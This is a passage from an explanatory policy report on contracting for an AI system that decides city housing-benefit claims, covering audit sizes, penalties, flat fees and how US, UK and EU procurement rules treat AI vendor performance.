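Rare disasters are harder to price than ordinary errors. A software fault that produced 1,000 wrong decisions would cost about $10,000, nearly a third of the quarter's pay, and a small company might not want to take that risk. Contracts usually limit it by capping the total penalty. With a cap of 25% of the quarter's fees, the vendor in the table that guessed on everything would pay $10,000 instead of $11,600 and end up with $30,000, still $400 less than the careful one. With a cap of 20%, it would end up with $32,000, more than the careful vendor. Once a vendor has reached its cap, further errors that quarter cost it nothing, so the contract then has to rely on the floor on refusals to discourage guessing.

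There is little evidence that strict terms drive vendors away. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), the head of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, warns that parts of a new federal AI clause could keep technology companies out of government work. Industry groups usually say this about contract terms they dislike, and nobody has counted the companies that stayed away. WISeR attracted 66 applicants, but its penalties are too mild to show how many would bid under stronger ones.

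### How many claims to check

The audit has two jobs, to catch errors often enough for the penalty to work and to estimate the overall error rate. For the second job, the number of claims the city needs is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the expected error rate, *d* is the margin the city will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. To estimate a 5% error rate within two percentage points, the city needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or about 456 claims. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of that size will give a result between 3% and 7% in about 19 quarters out of 20. Estimating the rate within one point would take about 1,825 claims, four times as many.

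In the example, a 5% audit covers 400 to 500 closures a quarter, so the audit rate that supports the penalty also gives a usable estimate. The sample needed hardly depends on the number of claims, so a town with 1,000 claims a quarter would have to check nearly a third of them.

The overall figure is a poor guide to refusals, which do tenants the most immediate harm. If the system refuses one claim in five, a sample of 456 contains about 91 refusals, and the margin of error for refusals alone is about 4.5 points. The city could instead check 456 of the 2,000 refusals. This would give a better estimate and catch about 23% of wrong refusals. The $200 penalty would then deter refusals with as little as a 9% chance of being wrong.

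If a caseworker who costs $40 an hour takes half an hour to check a claim, each check costs $20, and auditing 5% of claims adds $1 to the $4 fee for each claim. Checking the additional refusals would cost about $7,000 more a quarter. That is a lot to spend on supervising a cheap service, though CMS spent more than three times as much on running the recovery audit program in 2015 as it paid the auditors. A better comparison is with the cost of the caseworkers the system replaces. If deciding a claim by hand also costs $20, the audited system costs $5 for each claim it closes, a quarter as much.

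A city can save on audits by checking fewer decisions and raising the penalty, because deterrence depends only on the audit rate multiplied by the penalty. Auditing 1% of decisions would cost 20 cents a claim, and a penalty of $1,000 would keep the vendor's expected loss the same. But the city would then check only about 80 decisions a quarter. It would learn little about the error rate, and the amount the vendor owed would depend on whether the sample happened to contain one wrong decision or three. A small city might accept that and pool its results over a year.

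### A flat fee with a small bonus

The city could also stop tying pay to the number of claims closed, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when part of the work is hard to measure. It would pay the vendor a fixed $32,000 a quarter, plus a $1,600 bonus if audited accuracy was at least 95%. A vendor that guessed on every claim would earn $32,000, and a careful one $33,600. The 5% bonus would be enough, although a 10% multiplier wasn't, because guessing would no longer earn the vendor an extra $8,000.

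A vendor on a flat fee could refer 9,000 of the 10,000 claims, decide the easiest 1,000 perfectly, and still collect the full fee and the bonus. The city could require a minimum number of closures, but the vendor would then go back to closing doubtful claims whenever it was short of the minimum.

The choice between payment per claim with a penalty and a flat fee depends mostly on whether a checker can tell that a decision was wrong. For housing benefit, an experienced caseworker usually can, because there are written rules and a file, so the first is better. If the system advised tenants on which flat to take, nobody could audit its answers that way, and a flat fee would be safer.

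The flat fee also suits the first two quarters of any such contract. The city doesn't yet know the true error rate, the share of doubtful claims or how often its own checkers disagree, and it needs all three to set the penalty. During those months caseworkers can approve every refusal before it goes out. From the first day, WISeR instead paid its companies only for refusals.

### When the terms change

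HMRC raised Concentrix's commission in the middle of the contract, when the agency was getting poor results and depended heavily on the company. A city can protect itself by stating in the contract how the terms will change. The contract can define the penalty as 1.25 times the break-even value, for instance, which gives $200 in the example. If the city later halves the audit, the penalty doubles without a negotiation. The city also has to keep enough caseworkers to take the claims back, because otherwise the vendor has little reason to fear losing the contract.

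About three months after the penalties start, the city should also look for harms that nobody put on the list, as Toma and colleagues advise hospital teams to do. For instance, landlords might be turning away tenants whose claims are waiting with a caseworker, and no measure in the contract would show it. Whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, the new version should decide several hundred old claims before it handles live ones, with the previous version kept ready. Li and colleagues' tests showed that an upgraded model may not behave better than the one it replaces.

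### What procurement rules require

Public buyers already work under rules that relate to much of this. Most of these rules require the buyer to measure something, but few require the result to affect the vendor's pay.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets the main US federal rules on buying AI. The rules bind federal agencies, not cities, and cover contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025. Each contract must let the agency check the system's performance regularly, for example every quarter. When an agency runs its own tests, it must use data it has defined, which the vendor should not be able to access. A system that decides who gets help with housing would probably count as "high-impact", so its contract would also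 have to provide for minimum safeguards.

M-25-22 does not require agencies to attach consequences to test results, so an agency could follow every mandatory part of it and pay the vendor the same amount whatever the tests showed. The memorandum "strongly encouraged" agencies to use performance-based contracting, in which the buyer specifies the results it wants instead of the method. One of its tools is the quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out how the agency will check the work. Agencies may base incentives on the measures in that plan, but they first have to consider whether the measures fit the outcome they want and can capture performance at the start. OMB also encourages agencies to make vendors meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short.

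Later federal rules have done little to change that. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers language models. It requires agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into new contracts and, where possible, existing ones, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The principles concern a model's answers to its users more than whether a benefit decision was correct.

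The White House's executive order *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (April 30, 2026) makes fixed-price contracts the default for federal agencies, along with contracts that tie profit to performance measures "when appropriate". Officials have to justify any other type in writing. The order favors contracts that reward good work and penalize bad work. But it leaves the choice of measures to each agency and doesn't require any, so a contract that pays $4 a claim with no check on accuracy would seem to comply.

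The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued its own AI clause at the end of September 2026, and it took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may test a vendor's language model for truthfulness, safety and bias and may suspend its use at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a material change that worsens the model's performance or truthfulness. Suspension is a real consequence, but the clause as Will describes it sets no threshold for suspension and doesn't adjust the price. If the government ends a contract for cause, the clause caps the decommissioning costs the vendor must pay at 25% of the order.

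US cities have started to write their own contract terms. San José leads the GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments that share AI policies and contract language. According to slides published by the City of San José, the coalition's standard clauses for AI vendors cover performance, human oversight, continuing monitoring and audits. Local governments can choose whether to use them.

The United Kingdom's *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) isn't specific to AI, but it requires a public body that signs a contract worth more than £5 million to set and publish at least three performance indicators, unless indicators would be an inappropriate way to assess the supplier. The government's *Guidance* on these indicators (2025) lists exemptions, including "light touch" contracts, which include many social and health services. The buyer must rate the supplier at least once a year and publish the ratings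 for the three most important indicators, on a scale from "good" to "inadequate". This rating requirement has applied since January 2026, according to the government's *New legislative requirements under the Procurement Act 2023*.

The consequence is mainly reputational. The companion *Guidance* on contract performance notices (2025) explains that if a supplier has failed to improve after a proper chance, or its breach has led to damages, a settlement or partial termination, the buyer must publish that too. For the next five years, other public bodies may exclude the supplier from their contracts if they think the problem continues or is likely to recur. This could matter a great deal to a company that depends on government work, and it resembles the threat of removal that the WISeR companies face. But the Act doesn't tie the price to the ratings, and the buyer picks the indicators, so a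 vendor could earn three "good" ratings for speed, volume and uptime while nobody checked its decisions. Ward Hadaway's *First Contract Performance Notice published* describes the first notice, which gave a £432,000 contract for uniforms a "good" rating. The duty to set indicators wouldn't apply to the city's AI contract, which is far too small at about $160,000 a year.

Public buyers in the European Union may attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to a contract for high-risk AI. Under these clauses, the supplier promises an appropriate level of accuracy, and the buyer fills in the required level in an annex. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The buyer pays for its own auditor and normally for the supplier's time, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a failure.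 The supplier is then in default if it doesn't fix the defects within a reasonable period.

This gives the buyer a measure and a final sanction but no intermediate one. A supplier whose system decided 6% of claims wrongly, against a promised 5%, could keep earning its full fee while it worked on a remedy. One audit a year of 456 claims would catch only about 1% of the city's wrong decisions. The clauses form a schedule to a larger agreement, and any price adjustment would have to go in that agreement. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, considers the 2025 revision minor and finds the official commentary of little help in fitting the clauses into the larger agreement. A buyer who wanted a penalty for each wrong decision would have to write it from scratch.
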